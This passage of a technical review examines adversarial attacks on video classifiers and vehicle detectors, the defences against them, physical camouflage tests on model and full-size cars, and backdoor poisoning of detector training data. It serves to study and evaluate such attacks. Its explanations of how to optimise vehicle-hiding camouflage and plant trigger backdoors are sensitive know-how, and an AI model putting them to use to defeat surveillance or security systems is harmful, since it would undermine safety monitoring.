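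Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, added motion to the check. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Estimate how each pixel moved between an earlier frame and the current one.
2. Shift the earlier frame's pixels accordingly, with a little random noise, to predict the current frame.
3. Run the model on the real frame and on the prediction.
4. Flag the frame if the two outputs differ too much.

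AdvIT found over 95% of attacked frames and took between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 0.033 seconds, so only the fastest version could check every frame of a live stream.

Xiao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, and the detection rate barely changed. Their attack adjusts only the current frame, but the prediction consists of pixels from earlier frames. An attacker who controls the stream could adjust those too.

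AdvIT did much worse in later tests. *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024) tested it against four white-box attacks on four classifiers, using AUC to measure how well it separated attacked clips from clean ones. Against PGD, an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient, AdvIT scored between 0.842 and 0.970. Against the other three attacks it averaged 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Those attacks make the classifier give a wrong answer with low confidence, so its outputs for the real and predicted frames probably differ little.

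Song, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, found that AdvIT flagged only 9% to 31% of attacked videos. Some of the attacks add smooth noise or recolour the whole video in another style, which keeps neighbouring frames consistent. A newer attack, *ReToMe-VA* (2024), uses a video generator to alter details while preserving motion, which makes checks for consistency between frames even less effective.

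### Shuffling the frames

Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, found that action classifiers rely little on motion. They took 1,900 Kinetics-400 clips that four classifiers had all labelled correctly and replaced each clip with a single repeated frame from it. The classifiers still labelled 62% to 69% of the clips correctly. Adversarial perturbations depend far more on frame order than the classifiers do, as Li and colleagues' experiments with misaligned clips had suggested.

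The defence replaces each short run of frames with a run from a random nearby position, classifies ten such versions and combines the predictions. Hwang and colleagues give no running times, but ten classifications should take roughly ten times as much computation as one. The table shows accuracy on the clips that all four classifiers originally labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Clean, shuffled | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, shuffled | Attacked with knowledge of the shuffling |
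|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 2.3% | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 8.3% | 70.3% | 74.3% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 1.8% | 37.6% | 52.2% |

Hwang and colleagues should have doubted the results in the last column, where accuracy was higher against an attacker who knew the defence than against the ordinary attack. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack, so this result usually means that the informed attack was badly built. They suggested instead that there were too many possible frame orders for the attack to cover.

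In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested shuffling against stronger attacks, using UCF-101 clips and the Non-local classifier. Shuffling kept accuracy at 84.1% under an ordinary attack. Accuracy fell to 12.9% when the attack took the defence into account, and to 5.9% when it also averaged over many random shuffles. An existing attack that needs no knowledge of the defence also cut accuracy to 12.9%. It combines gradients from several frame orders, much as Li and colleagues did.

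In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) confirmed the result on a wider range of classifiers, using 100 Kinetics-400 clips and perturbations twice as large as those in the original test. They attacked the defended classifier whenever they could compute or approximate a gradient through the defence. Under a standard multi-step attack, average accuracy was 5.3% with shuffling and 5.2% with no defence. Rotating the frames gave the highest accuracy of the six simple transformations they compared, at 14.0%.

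Shuffling is also poorly suited to surveillance, because the order of frames can be what distinguishes two events. Someone getting into a car and someone getting out produce much the same frames in the opposite order. Hwang and colleagues trained a small classifier on artificial clips that differed only in which of eight directions an object moved. Shuffling all the frames cut its accuracy to 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

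### Separate normalisation for different attacks

Adversarial training tends to protect a classifier against the kind of attack used in training but gives little protection against other kinds. Lo and Patel (2020) measured this in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, using a 3D ResNeXt-101 classifier on UCF-101. After training on small changes to every pixel, the classifier correctly labelled 49.0% of clips with such changes, but only 5.0% of clips with an adversarial rectangle in each frame. After training on rectangles, it correctly labelled 69.0% of clips with rectangles and 12.5% of those with small changes.

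They traced part of the problem to batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread in training. If a value averages 10 on clean clips and 14 on attacked ones, subtracting a shared average of 12 leaves the clean values too low and the attacked ones too high. Subtracting each group's own average centres both on zero.

The MultiBN system has one normalisation branch for clean clips, one for perturbations spread across the frame and one for patterns confined to a visible area. The branches share the rest of the classifier's weights. A smaller network estimates which kind of clip it has received and sets each branch's influence accordingly. The table compares MultiBN with ordinary training on both attacks together.

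| UCF-101 input | No defence | Both attacks, one branch | MultiBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.0% | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Small changes to every pixel | 3.3% | 38.1% | 44.6% |
| Rectangle in each frame | 0.5% | 51.4% | 58.6% |
| Patterned border (not used in training) | 1.6% | 18.5% | 44.3% |
| Scattered altered pixels (not used in training) | 8.4% | 49.6% | 53.7% |
| Same clip correct in all five versions | 0.0% | 17.3% | 34.8% |

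MultiBN performs clearly better than the single branch, particularly against the border attack, but it loses almost 15 percentage points of accuracy on clean clips. Automatic branch selection seems to cause much of that loss, because clean accuracy was 83.7% when the researchers picked the branch by hand. On HMDB-51, a harder dataset, clean accuracy fell from 65.1% to 51.1%, and MultiBN classified only 5.0% of clips correctly in all five versions.

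The attacks in the table had white-box access to the whole system, including the network that chooses the branch. When Lo and Patel made the attack try to fool that network as well, accuracy rose. That alone would be as suspicious as the shuffling result, but larger perturbations lowered accuracy, as expected, and unlimited ones reduced it to zero. The standard attacks took only five steps, although MultiBN was also more accurate than the single branch at the other step counts they tried.

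They report that the extra branches add few parameters, but give no running times. Training probably adds more computation than the branches do, since the attacks have to be recomputed throughout. Researchers are still working to reduce that computation for video, for example in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025).

### Compressing and rebuilding the clip

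Compression discards fine detail, so it might discard a perturbation too. Ordinary JPEG compression did not help in a test by Jiang and colleagues, who measured 8.9% accuracy under attack both with and without it. Song and colleagues designed a stronger form of compression, called SecVid, to remove perturbations from a video before it is classified. One network converts each frame into a larger set of numbers, most of them near zero. SecVid then rounds groups of these numbers to the nearest of 1,024 reference points, and a second network rebuilds the frame from the result.

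Rounding can remove a small change. With reference points at 0.2 and 0.6, a value of 0.25 still rounds to 0.2 after an attacker raises it to 0.31. But 0.38 rounds to 0.2 and 0.42 rounds to 0.6, so rounding increases a change of 0.04 to 0.4. An attacker who can find values near a rounding boundary could exploit this.

Song and colleagues tested SecVid on 3,911 attacked videos from UCF-101 and HMDB-51, using the classifiers C3D and I3D. They used only videos that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so accuracy without a defence was zero. The ranges below cover 20 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset. DiffPure adds noise to each frame and removes it with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into realistic pictures. ComDefend compresses and rebuilds each frame with neural networks.

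| Defence | Attacked videos handled correctly | Time per video |
|---|---|---|
| SecVid | 79.2–100% | 14–34 ms |
| DiffPure | 53.6–71.3% | 446–463 ms |
| ComDefend | 18.3–85.1% | 13–25 ms |
| Adversarial training | 38.2–64.9% | about 6–11 ms, as with no defence |
| AdvIT (flags attacks only) | 9.2–31.2% | 434–439 ms |

SecVid also lowered accuracy on clean videos only slightly. C3D lost 4.6 percentage points on UCF-101, where it had scored 78.3%, and 3.3 points on HMDB-51, where it had scored 60.2%. I3D started higher, at 87.6% and 62.5%, and lost 2.4 and 2.2 points.

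The paper's reported improvement of 38.5% to 866.2% is relative to other defences. The 866.2% figure compares SecVid with simple changes such as cropping and rotating, on I3D and UCF-101. Average accuracy was 23.9% with those changes and 88.8% with SecVid, less than a fourfold increase. Song and colleagues got the larger figure by averaging the ratios for the five attacks, and most of it comes from one attack, where accuracy rose from 2.8% to 96.5%. The 38.5% figure compares SecVid with DiffPure on C3D and UCF-101, where average accuracy was 65.3% with DiffPure and 87.7% with SecVid. Averaging the ratios there gives a gain of about 35%, slightly below the published figure.

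None of the five main attacks took SecVid into account. In a further test, which Song and colleagues describe as adaptive, they covered 5% of each frame with a patch of random noise. SecVid still got 72.0% to 89.3% of these videos right. But the noise was not based on any knowledge of how SecVid works, so the attack was not adaptive in the usual sense. Rounding does block the gradient, but a standard workaround is to compute the gradient as if the cleaning step left the video unchanged. This approximation should work fairly well against SecVid because SecVid's rebuilt videos closely resemble the originals. Until someone tries it, the 79.2% to 100% range applies only to attackers who don't know that SecVid is there.

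Jiang and colleagues' defence, VideoPure, cleans the whole clip with a video diffusion model and takes a vote over several cleaned versions. In their UCF-101 tests with Non-local, accuracy was 96% on clean clips, 94.1% under ordinary PGD and 100% when PGD took the defence into account, even with perturbations four times as large. An attack that improves accuracy and does no better with larger perturbations is almost certainly failing for technical reasons. The attack that combines several frame orders cut accuracy to 55.4% without taking VideoPure into account, so 55.4% is a better upper limit on VideoPure's robustness than 100%. VideoPure is also slow, taking 8.5 seconds for a 32-frame clip on an NVIDIA 3090 graphics card.

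### Asking a vision-language model

A perturbation computed to fool one classifier may not fool a model that learned from different data. Mumcu and Yilmaz use this in a detector called VLAD, which compares the classifier's answer with that of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP scores 32 frames of the clip against the name of every action. VLAD averages the scores over the frames and converts them into probabilities. If p is the classifier's set of probabilities and q is CLIP's, the suspicion score is:

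½ [Σ p log(p/q) + Σ q log(q/p)]

Suppose the classifier gives two possible actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If CLIP gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.04, but if CLIP gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 1.25. VLAD flags a clip if its score exceeds a threshold set on clean videos. Before scoring, the better of VLAD's two versions rounds the classifier's top probability up to 1 and the rest down to 0, which helps when an attack leaves the classifier unsure.

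Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the attack detector VLAD on Kinetics-400 with four classifiers (MViT, CSN, X3D and SlowFast) and four attacks (PGD, a one-step version of PGD, an attack on a single frame and a flickering-colour attack). The better version of VLAD had an average AUC of 0.911 and a minimum of 0.837. A detector based on shuffling averaged 0.645, and AdvIT averaged 0.552. VLAD processed 78 frames a second on an old graphics card and 290 on a recent one, which is fast enough for ordinary video. It flags attacks but does not recover the correct label.

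VLAD's false alarms could be a problem in continuous use. If a classifier produces 13,500 labels an hour, flagging 1% of clean clips would mean 135 false alarms an hour. The test also used only clips that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The classifiers that Sultani and colleagues tried on UCF-Crime were wrong most of the time, and VLAD would probably flag many such mistakes as attacks.

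Mumcu and Yilmaz did not test an attack on the classifier and CLIP together, and they acknowledge that one could succeed. Replayed footage and the opacity attack that Yi and colleagues demonstrated wouldn't need to target CLIP separately, because both models would receive the same false images and could easily produce matching results.

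## Simulated and filmed tests of patterns that hide vehicles

An attacker who can't access the video stream can still put a printed or painted pattern in front of the camera. Researchers have tested such patterns mostly in driving simulators, less often on model cars, and very rarely on full-size cars.

### Computing a pattern for many views

In the best-known early example, from 2019, Thys and colleagues used a cardboard patch to hide people from the object detector YOLOv2. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to cars seen from above. They started with random pixels, pasted the patch into hundreds of photographs, and adjusted the pixels to lower the highest objectness score in each picture. To keep the patch printable, they penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring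 pixels.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, later reran the digital part of that study and varied the smoothness penalty. In one layout, the patch lowered objectness by 33% with no penalty, by about 80% with a moderate one and by 47% with a very strong one. Some smoothing therefore helps even in digital tests, but too much turns the patch into a nearly uniform colour.

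The standard way to make a pattern work outdoors, by optimising its average effect over many random views, is called expectation over transformation. Let T be the pattern, c one set of conditions (camera direction, distance and light), R(T, c) the picture of the object under those conditions, and s the detector's confidence in the object. The attacker looks for the T that solves:

minimise E[s(R(T, c))] over conditions c drawn at random

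No computer can average over every condition, so at each step the software draws a small batch of conditions, averages the confidence over them and adjusts T along the gradient. Du and colleagues varied the patch's size, rotation, brightness and contrast. Simulations of whole cars also vary the camera's position and often the weather.

A pattern can achieve a low average detection confidence and still fail from some directions. Suppose the detector's confidence for a car is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 from three directions with pattern A, and 0.4 from all three with pattern B. The averages are 0.37 and 0.40, so the optimisation favours A. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, however, the system still detects the car with pattern A from the third direction and never detects the car with pattern B.

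### Why cars need full-body camouflage

A street-level camera cannot see a patch on a car's roof, and a patch on the door goes out of view when the car turns. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a solution that works for clothing, where a small pattern repeats across the whole garment so that part of it always faces the camera. This is less suitable for cars because the same pattern would have to work on the front, side and roof, which look very different. Flat patches can also fail on people. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a patch called AdvYOLO, probably the one from 2019, hid simulated people from Faster R-CNN in only 2.7% of attempts.

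Researchers therefore moved to adversarial camouflage. They wrap a flat image, the texture, around the bodywork of a 3D car model. A renderer, the program that draws the car, can show it from any camera position, and the detector processes the drawing. To improve the texture, the attacker needs to know how each point on it affects the detector's confidence, so the gradient has to pass back through the renderer.

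Ordinary renderers that simulate light realistically don't provide this gradient. CAMOU, from about the same time as the cardboard patch, got around this by training a second neural network to predict the detector's score for a given texture. Liu and colleagues point out that this network didn't render the car, so its predictions could differ from the detector's response to an actual rendering. Another group searched for textures with a genetic algorithm, but there were too many possible colours to search well.

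Differentiable renderers do provide the gradient, although they simplify the lighting to do so. FCA (2022) used one to design a pattern covering the whole car body, which helped when something blocked part of the view. DTA (2022) trained a neural network to reproduce effects such as shadows. ACTIVE (2023) changed how the pattern maps onto the bodywork so that it suits different vehicles, and RAUCA (2024) added different kinds of weather.

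Liu and colleagues tried to make realistic images while keeping the gradients needed to optimise the pattern. They rendered the painted panels with a differentiable renderer and the windows, wheels and background with a realistic one, then combined the two images. They also rearranged the flat texture to reduce stretching on curved panels, since a pattern that looks right on the 3D model is of little use if a printed sheet distorts it on a real bonnet.

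### Two recent improvements

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, identified two weaknesses in how these methods update the texture. One is that a distant car fills few pixels, so a picture of it provides gradients for only scattered points on the texture, while a picture of a nearby car provides them for most of it. Their method copies the gradient at each of these points to close neighbours that have none.

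The other weakness is that gradients from different views can conflict. If the gradient from one view makes a point three steps lighter and the gradient from another makes it two steps darker, the sum is one step lighter, which helps the first view only slightly and harms the second. Liang and colleagues process the view with the worst result first, then remove from each later gradient the part that repeats or opposes the earlier ones. Combined with copying gradients to neighbours, which produced most of the gain, this cut the car's average precision (AP) on YOLOv3 from 11.8 to 2.2.

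*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual 3D model with Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs an object from photographs as a large set of soft, coloured blobs. This method produces realistic pictures quickly and provides gradients. Ordinarily, though, the light in the original photographs becomes part of each blob's colour, so the colour changes with the viewing direction. The optimisation could then give the same door a different pattern for each camera position, which paint cannot do. *R-PGA* therefore stores surface colour separately from light and alters only the surface colour.

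They also address the problem with averages by drawing difficult conditions more often. They show that this is equivalent to minimising a function that gives extra weight to the worst cases. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is:

log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)

For the invented patterns above, this gives 1.54 for A and 1.50 for B, so the optimisation now favours B, which hides the car from all three directions.

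### What the simulations found

Liang and colleagues made the most useful comparison of the older patterns by testing them on the same car in CARLA, a driving simulator. They treated YOLOv3 as the model the attacker knows. The last column averages their results for five other detectors: YOLOX, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, DETR and PVT.

| Pattern | AP on YOLOv3 | Average AP on five other detectors |
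|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 95.3 |
| FCA (2022) | 52.6 | 64.9 |
| DTA (2022) | 54.5 | 63.3 |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 32.2 | 43.7 |
| RAUCA (2024) | 13.2 | 27.4 |
| Liang and colleagues (2025) | 2.2 | 20.0 |

The patterns have improved a great deal, including on detectors that the attacker did not use to design them. They are still less effective on those detectors, however. The newest pattern in the table lowered AP by 88 points on YOLOv3 and by an average of 75 points on the other detectors, and AP remained at 28 on Mask R-CNN and PVT. The paper's abstract describes the gains over RAUCA as increases in attack success rate, but the figures it gives are differences in AP.

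AP under RAUCA fell from 38.7 with the camera level with the car to 13.3 at an elevation of 20° and zero at 60°. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the tyres and other unpainted parts, which are easier to see from low down. A camera six metres up a pole sees a car 15 metres away at roughly 20°, so street cameras may be easier to fool than cameras in other vehicles. At 60°, though, YOLOv3's AP was only 45.3 even for the unpainted car.

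That weakness affects the results of Lou and colleagues even more, because their test includes views from directly overhead. Their pattern cut AP from 52.5 to 2.3 on YOLOv3, and from 65.1 to 7.7 on average across five other detectors. The starting values are low because the detectors often missed even an ordinary car in many of the views. In the same test, FCA lowered AP on YOLOv3 by less than three points, compared with almost 38 in the test by Liang and colleagues. The 2025 pattern left an AP of 12.1, compared with only 2.2 in its creators' test. AP values from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking patterns.

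Two stronger detectors were much harder to fool. On the same images, DINO had an AP of 89.9 without camouflage and 74.2 with it, while GLIP, which learned from text as well as pictures, fell from 93.9 to 67.5. These results suggest that a good detector withstands most of the attack, at least when the attacker computed the pattern on YOLOv3, although Lou and colleagues present them as evidence that their attack compromises even advanced systems. The test did not include patterns computed directly on DINO or GLIP, which an attacker with access to those detectors could produce.

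The simulated distances were also short. Liang and colleagues placed the camera 5 to 15 metres from the car, and Lou and colleagues placed it 5 to 20 metres away. Many surveillance cameras watch vehicles from much further. Within their range, Liang and colleagues found no steady trend for the older patterns as the distance grew.

### Tests on model cars

Lou and colleagues printed several patterns as stickers for a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5 and took about 1,200 photographs of each. They tested only YOLOv3, the detector they had used to compute their own pattern. RAUCA-E2E is a 2025 version of RAUCA.

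| Pattern | AP in simulation | Model car, normal light | Model car, low light | Model car, average over three light levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| DTA | 34.6 | 80.4 | 90.7 | 83.3 |
| ACTIVE | 19.3 | 24.3 | 39.6 | 32.8 |
| Liang and colleagues | 12.1 | 23.5 | 81.5 | 56.2 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11.2 | 22.1 | 45.3 | 34.5 |
| Lou and colleagues | 2.3 | 18.5 | 36.4 | 28.4 |

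Results in simulation were a poor guide to results on the models. The pattern by Liang and colleagues beat ACTIVE in simulation, but on the models it only roughly matched ACTIVE in normal light and almost stopped working in low light. ACTIVE held up well and came second overall. Lou and colleagues name RAUCA-E2E as their closest competitor, 6.1 points behind, but their figures show that ACTIVE was closer, at 4.4 points behind.

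An AP of 28.4 is still a large drop from 91.3, so the effect persists when the pattern is printed and photographed. But Lou and colleagues photographed the models only from elevations of 30° and 60°, which favoured the attacker by leaving out the low angles at which Liang and colleagues found camouflage least effective. Liang and colleagues also tested 1:24 models from three elevations, and again found the lower ones harder for the attacker.

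A scale model also removes many of the difficulties of a real street. The camera was 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres at full size, with none of the haze, vibration or compression that affects a distant roadside camera. Stickers on a toy don't show how a pattern would look on glossy paint with dirt and reflections. The camera can also affect the result. Woo and Lee cite a 2024 study of person detectors in which differences in cameras' built-in image processing strongly affected how well printed patches worked.

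### Tests with a projector

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, sought a less conspicuous pattern. They trained an image generator to recolour vehicles in photographs to lower the detector's confidence while making each vehicle resemble its surroundings or something common in that kind of scene, such as trees beside a car park. On aerial photographs from New Zealand, AP fell from about 98 to between 11 and 28 on the two detectors used in training. On detectors not used in training, AP was 11 to 39 for the edited vehicles. In a separate test on COCO photographs, ordinary denoising and smoothing gave only limited protection.

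Recolouring alone caused some of the drop in AP and was, in some cases, an effective no-box attack. When Fang and colleagues left the detector out of the training, AP on the aerial photographs still fell to between 53 and 92, depending on the detector and the style.

These scores are not directly comparable with those for painted 3D models, because the generator edits each photograph separately. The pattern can therefore change from one picture to the next, whereas a real car has the same paint job whichever angle it is seen from. The claim that people find the results inconspicuous is also weaker than it sounds. In the main survey, volunteers chose which of three edited vehicles best matched the colours and texture of a reference area, but they did not have to find the vehicle or decide whether anything looked suspicious.

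For the physical test, Fang and colleagues projected the edited images onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room and photographed them with a phone beside the projector. The printed cars were 180 mm long. The test used 15 images, nine based on aerial photographs and six on COCO photographs, and they report a success rate of 100%.

That figure depends heavily on the confidence thresholds. An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence in the vehicle fell below 0.948 for the aerial images or 0.806 for the others. These thresholds gave the best balance of precision and recall on a validation set, but they are very high for a system meant to avoid missing vehicles. Confidence reached almost 0.55 in one group of aerial images and almost 0.71 in one group of COCO images, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 might have detected some of those vehicles.

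Fifteen images are also too few to establish a rate near 100%. An attack with a true success rate of 82% would succeed on all 15 images in about one in 20 such tests. The experiment shows that the colours remain effective when projected and photographed with a phone, but it does not test paint, a moving car or viewpoints other than the one each pattern was generated for.

### Full-size cars filmed from above

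In the test closest to real surveillance, from 2021, Du and colleagues filmed three full-size cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres above a side street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. They put a printed patch of about one square metre on the car's roof or, in the side street only, laid three long printed strips on the ground around the car. With the strips, a driver could park inside a prepared pattern without altering the vehicle.

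The score is the average objectness with the patch divided by the average without it. A score of 1 means the patch had no effect, and lower scores mean a stronger attack. The table gives the results for parked cars.

| Car and site | Light | Roof patch | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, side street | Sun | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Grey, side street | Shade | 0.26 | not tested |
| White, side street | Sun | 0.29 | 0.75 |
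| White, side street | Shade | 0.20 | not tested |
| Grey, car park | Sun | 0.51 | not tested |
| White, car park | Sun | 0.75 | not tested |
| Blue, car park | Shade | 0.21 | not tested |

If a car normally has an objectness of 0.9, a ratio of 0.20 lowers it to 0.18, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would usually miss the car. A ratio of 0.75 lowers it to about 0.68, so the detector would usually still find the car. The roof patch also worked on moving cars in the side street, with ratios of 0.34 for the grey car and 0.29 for the white one.

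Some outdoor results contradicted the digital tests. In digital tests of the side street, the strips lowered objectness by 81% and the roof patch by 71%, but outdoors the roof patch did better on both cars. The roof patch also did better digitally in the car park than in the side street, lowering objectness by 88%, but outdoors the same grey and white cars were much harder to hide in the car park. The extra height may explain part of the difference, but the two sites also had different patches and surroundings.

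Woo and Lee suggest that the strips did worse outdoors because they have to line up with the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. Small placement errors or a change of viewpoint can therefore spoil the strips' effect. Their paper includes the 2021 outdoor measurements alongside its own digital tests, so it does not add a second outdoor experiment.

Their digital results also show that the best layout depends on the score. The strips reduced objectness more, by 86% against 73% for the roof patch. The roof patch reduced AP slightly more, from 56.2 for unpatched cars to 6.0, against 7.5 for the strips. Both papers conclude that adding simulated rain, fog and snow to the optimisation doesn't help the attacker, but in Woo and Lee's tests this also depends on the score. It made the drop in objectness smaller but lowered AP further, from 6.0 to 4.1 for the roof patch and from 7.5 to 4.9 for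 the strips.

The attacker had strong advantages in the outdoor test. Du and colleagues had white-box access to the detector and computed each patch from hundreds of photographs of the site where they would use it. The detector was also fairly weak, with an AP of 50 on its own test images. Du and colleagues didn't print a random pattern for comparison. In the digital tests, random roof patches lowered objectness by 29% in the side street and 51% in the car park, so part of the outdoor effect may come from covering the roof.

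Du and colleagues present their work as a warning about satellite images too, but they filmed from a much lower height. In a satellite image at 30 cm per pixel, their roof patch would cover only about four pixels by three. Full-size tests are rare partly because they are expensive. Du and colleagues could not test every combination of car, light and movement because of the cost of staff and flight approval, and they could not control the weather.

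### From missed frames to missed cars

All these results describe single frames or averages over frames, whereas a surveillance system has a car in view for seconds or minutes. If a detector missed a camouflaged car in 80% of frames, and each frame were independent, the chance of missing it in all 25 frames of a one-second pass would be 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%.

Real frames are not independent, because whatever makes the detector miss the car in one frame is usually still there in the next. In the extreme case, the detector misses the car in every frame of 80% of passes and finds it in every frame of the other 20%. The miss rate per frame is still 80%, but the chance of at least one detection drops from 99.6% to 20%. If the frames formed five independent groups of five, with the same result for every frame in a group, the chance would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

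In simulations, Lou and colleagues plotted the failures of three older patterns against camera direction and height, and the failures clustered in similar regions for all three. They attribute this to the car's shape and unpainted parts. A car driving straight towards a camera may stay in a region where the camouflage works for its whole approach. A car turning at a junction shows the camera its front, side and rear within a few seconds, so the detector has several different views in which to find it.

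One detection may not be enough to raise an alarm either, because many trackers start following an object only after several detections, to avoid following false ones. The table shows the chance that a system reports the car in the example under three possible rules.

| Detections needed in 25 frames | Independent frames | Same result in all 25 frames |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.6% | 20% |
| Three, anywhere | 90.2% | 20% |
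| Three in a row | 14.1% | 20% |

A strict rule can therefore undo most of the benefit of watching for longer. Correlation between frames can also help the defender. Under the strictest rule, the system catches the car slightly more often when all frames share the same result, because its few detections come together. Trackers can bridge short gaps, so camouflage that fails as the car enters the view may be of little use afterwards. Some attacks also target the tracker itself. PapMOT (Woo and Lee, 2024) uses printed patches to disrupt the links between detections as well as the detections themselves.

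Correlation also limits what the outdoor footage can establish. At 25 frames a second, the 4,699 side-street frames with patches in the study by Du and colleagues amount to about three minutes of video, and the 1,084 car-park frames to 43 seconds. Another minute of the same parked car would add 1,500 frames but almost no new information, whereas 50 separate drives past the camera, in different light and from different directions, would give a rough estimate of how often the car passes undetected.

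## Experiments that poison training data

An attacker who can tamper with a detector's training data can teach it to make a mistake, then trigger that mistake later with a sticker or an everyday object. The sticker doesn't have to be an adversarial patch, because the model learns during training how to respond to it. Camouflage, by contrast, has to fool a detector that the attacker had no part in building.

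### How a trigger and false labels plant a backdoor

Training software feeds the model an example, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. In the simplest poisoning attack, someone takes some of the training images, adds a trigger such as a small coloured square, and replaces the labels with the class that the model should later output. The software then minimises:

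Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean examples, plus Σ L(f(x′), y′) over the poisoned ones

Here x′ is an image with the trigger added, and y′ is its false label.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of cars, and the attacker adds the square to 100 of them and labels those 100 "truck". A model that doesn't use the square can't separate those 100 from the other 900, so it does best by giving every picture a probability of 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "truck". If the loss is −log of the probability given to the label, the average loss is then about 0.33. A model that uses the square can match all 1,000 labels and bring the loss close to zero, so training favours learning the square. The trained model still classifies pictures without the square normally, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

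The false labels can do damage even if the model never learns the square, perhaps because the square is too small or faint. With 400 false labels instead of 100, such a model would give every car a 0.4 probability of being a truck and would misclassify many cars without the square as trucks.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls attacks with false labels "dirty-label" and attacks that keep the correct labels "clean-label". In a clean-label attack, the attacker would put the square only on pictures of real trucks, so someone checking the labels against the pictures would find nothing wrong. But the attack is harder to carry out, because the model can already predict the label from the truck and so learns little from the square.

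The poisoning rate is normally the share of all examples that are poisoned, but some papers use a different total. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, poisoned 30% of the clips in one class of UCF-101, which was 30 clips, or 0.3% of the dataset. In the detector studies below, a 30% rate usually means 30% of all images.

### Four aims for an attack on a detector

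A backdoor can make a detector fail in more ways than a classifier, because a classifier gives only one answer per image. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four attack aims and tested each on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, using poisoned copies of the photo collections COCO and PASCAL VOC. It assumed an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset but does not control how anyone trains on it. The target class was "person".

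| Aim | Change to the labels | Images poisoned | ASR | ASR after further training on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent an object | Add a box of the target class around the trigger | 10% | 95.4–98.3% | 92.1–93.8% |
| Relabel one object | Give the object next to the trigger the target class | 30% | 59.4–88.2% | 17.6–18.1% |
| Relabel all objects | Give every object in the image the target class | 30% | 47.4–75.7% | 13.9–14.5% |
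| Make an object vanish | Delete the box of the object next to the trigger | 20% | 55.3–80.0% | 50.9–63.0% |

Inventing an object is easiest because the detector only has to recognise the trigger, whereas the other aims require it to combine the trigger with whatever object is there. Relabelling every object is hardest, probably because a single trigger in the corner of the image has to affect objects far away.

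A trigger that makes a poisoned detector miss an object has the same effect as good camouflage. Chan and colleagues counted a person as hidden if the detector's confidence dropped from above 0.5 to below it, which is similar to how an alarm threshold works. Average confidence in the hidden people was below 0.22 with the trigger and above 0.75 without it. Fewer than 5% of people vanished when the researchers tried the trigger on unpoisoned detectors, so it did not work simply by covering part of the person.

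Hiding a rarer class was harder. With "sheep" as the target, 37.2% of sheep vanished, compared with 67.3% of people for the same detector and dataset. The poisoning rate was only 1%, because few images contain sheep. An attacker who wants to hide an unusual type of vehicle may face the same shortage of images in a general dataset, but not in one built around that vehicle.

These aims are still standard. *ODPure* (2026) sorts attacks into misclassification, disappearance and generation. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a later attack, Detector Collapse, in which one backdoor causes all three across a whole scene.

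### A test on military and civilian vehicles

Researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO repeated the relabel-all attack on vehicles (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *AutoDetect*, is mainly about finding poisoned images. They collected 1,456 public pictures showing 2,438 civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. They added a patch to the corner of some training images, relabelled every vehicle in those images as a military truck, and fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv10 on the altered data. They measured accuracy on clean images with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranges cover nine patch sizes.

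| Detector | Images poisoned | ASR | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
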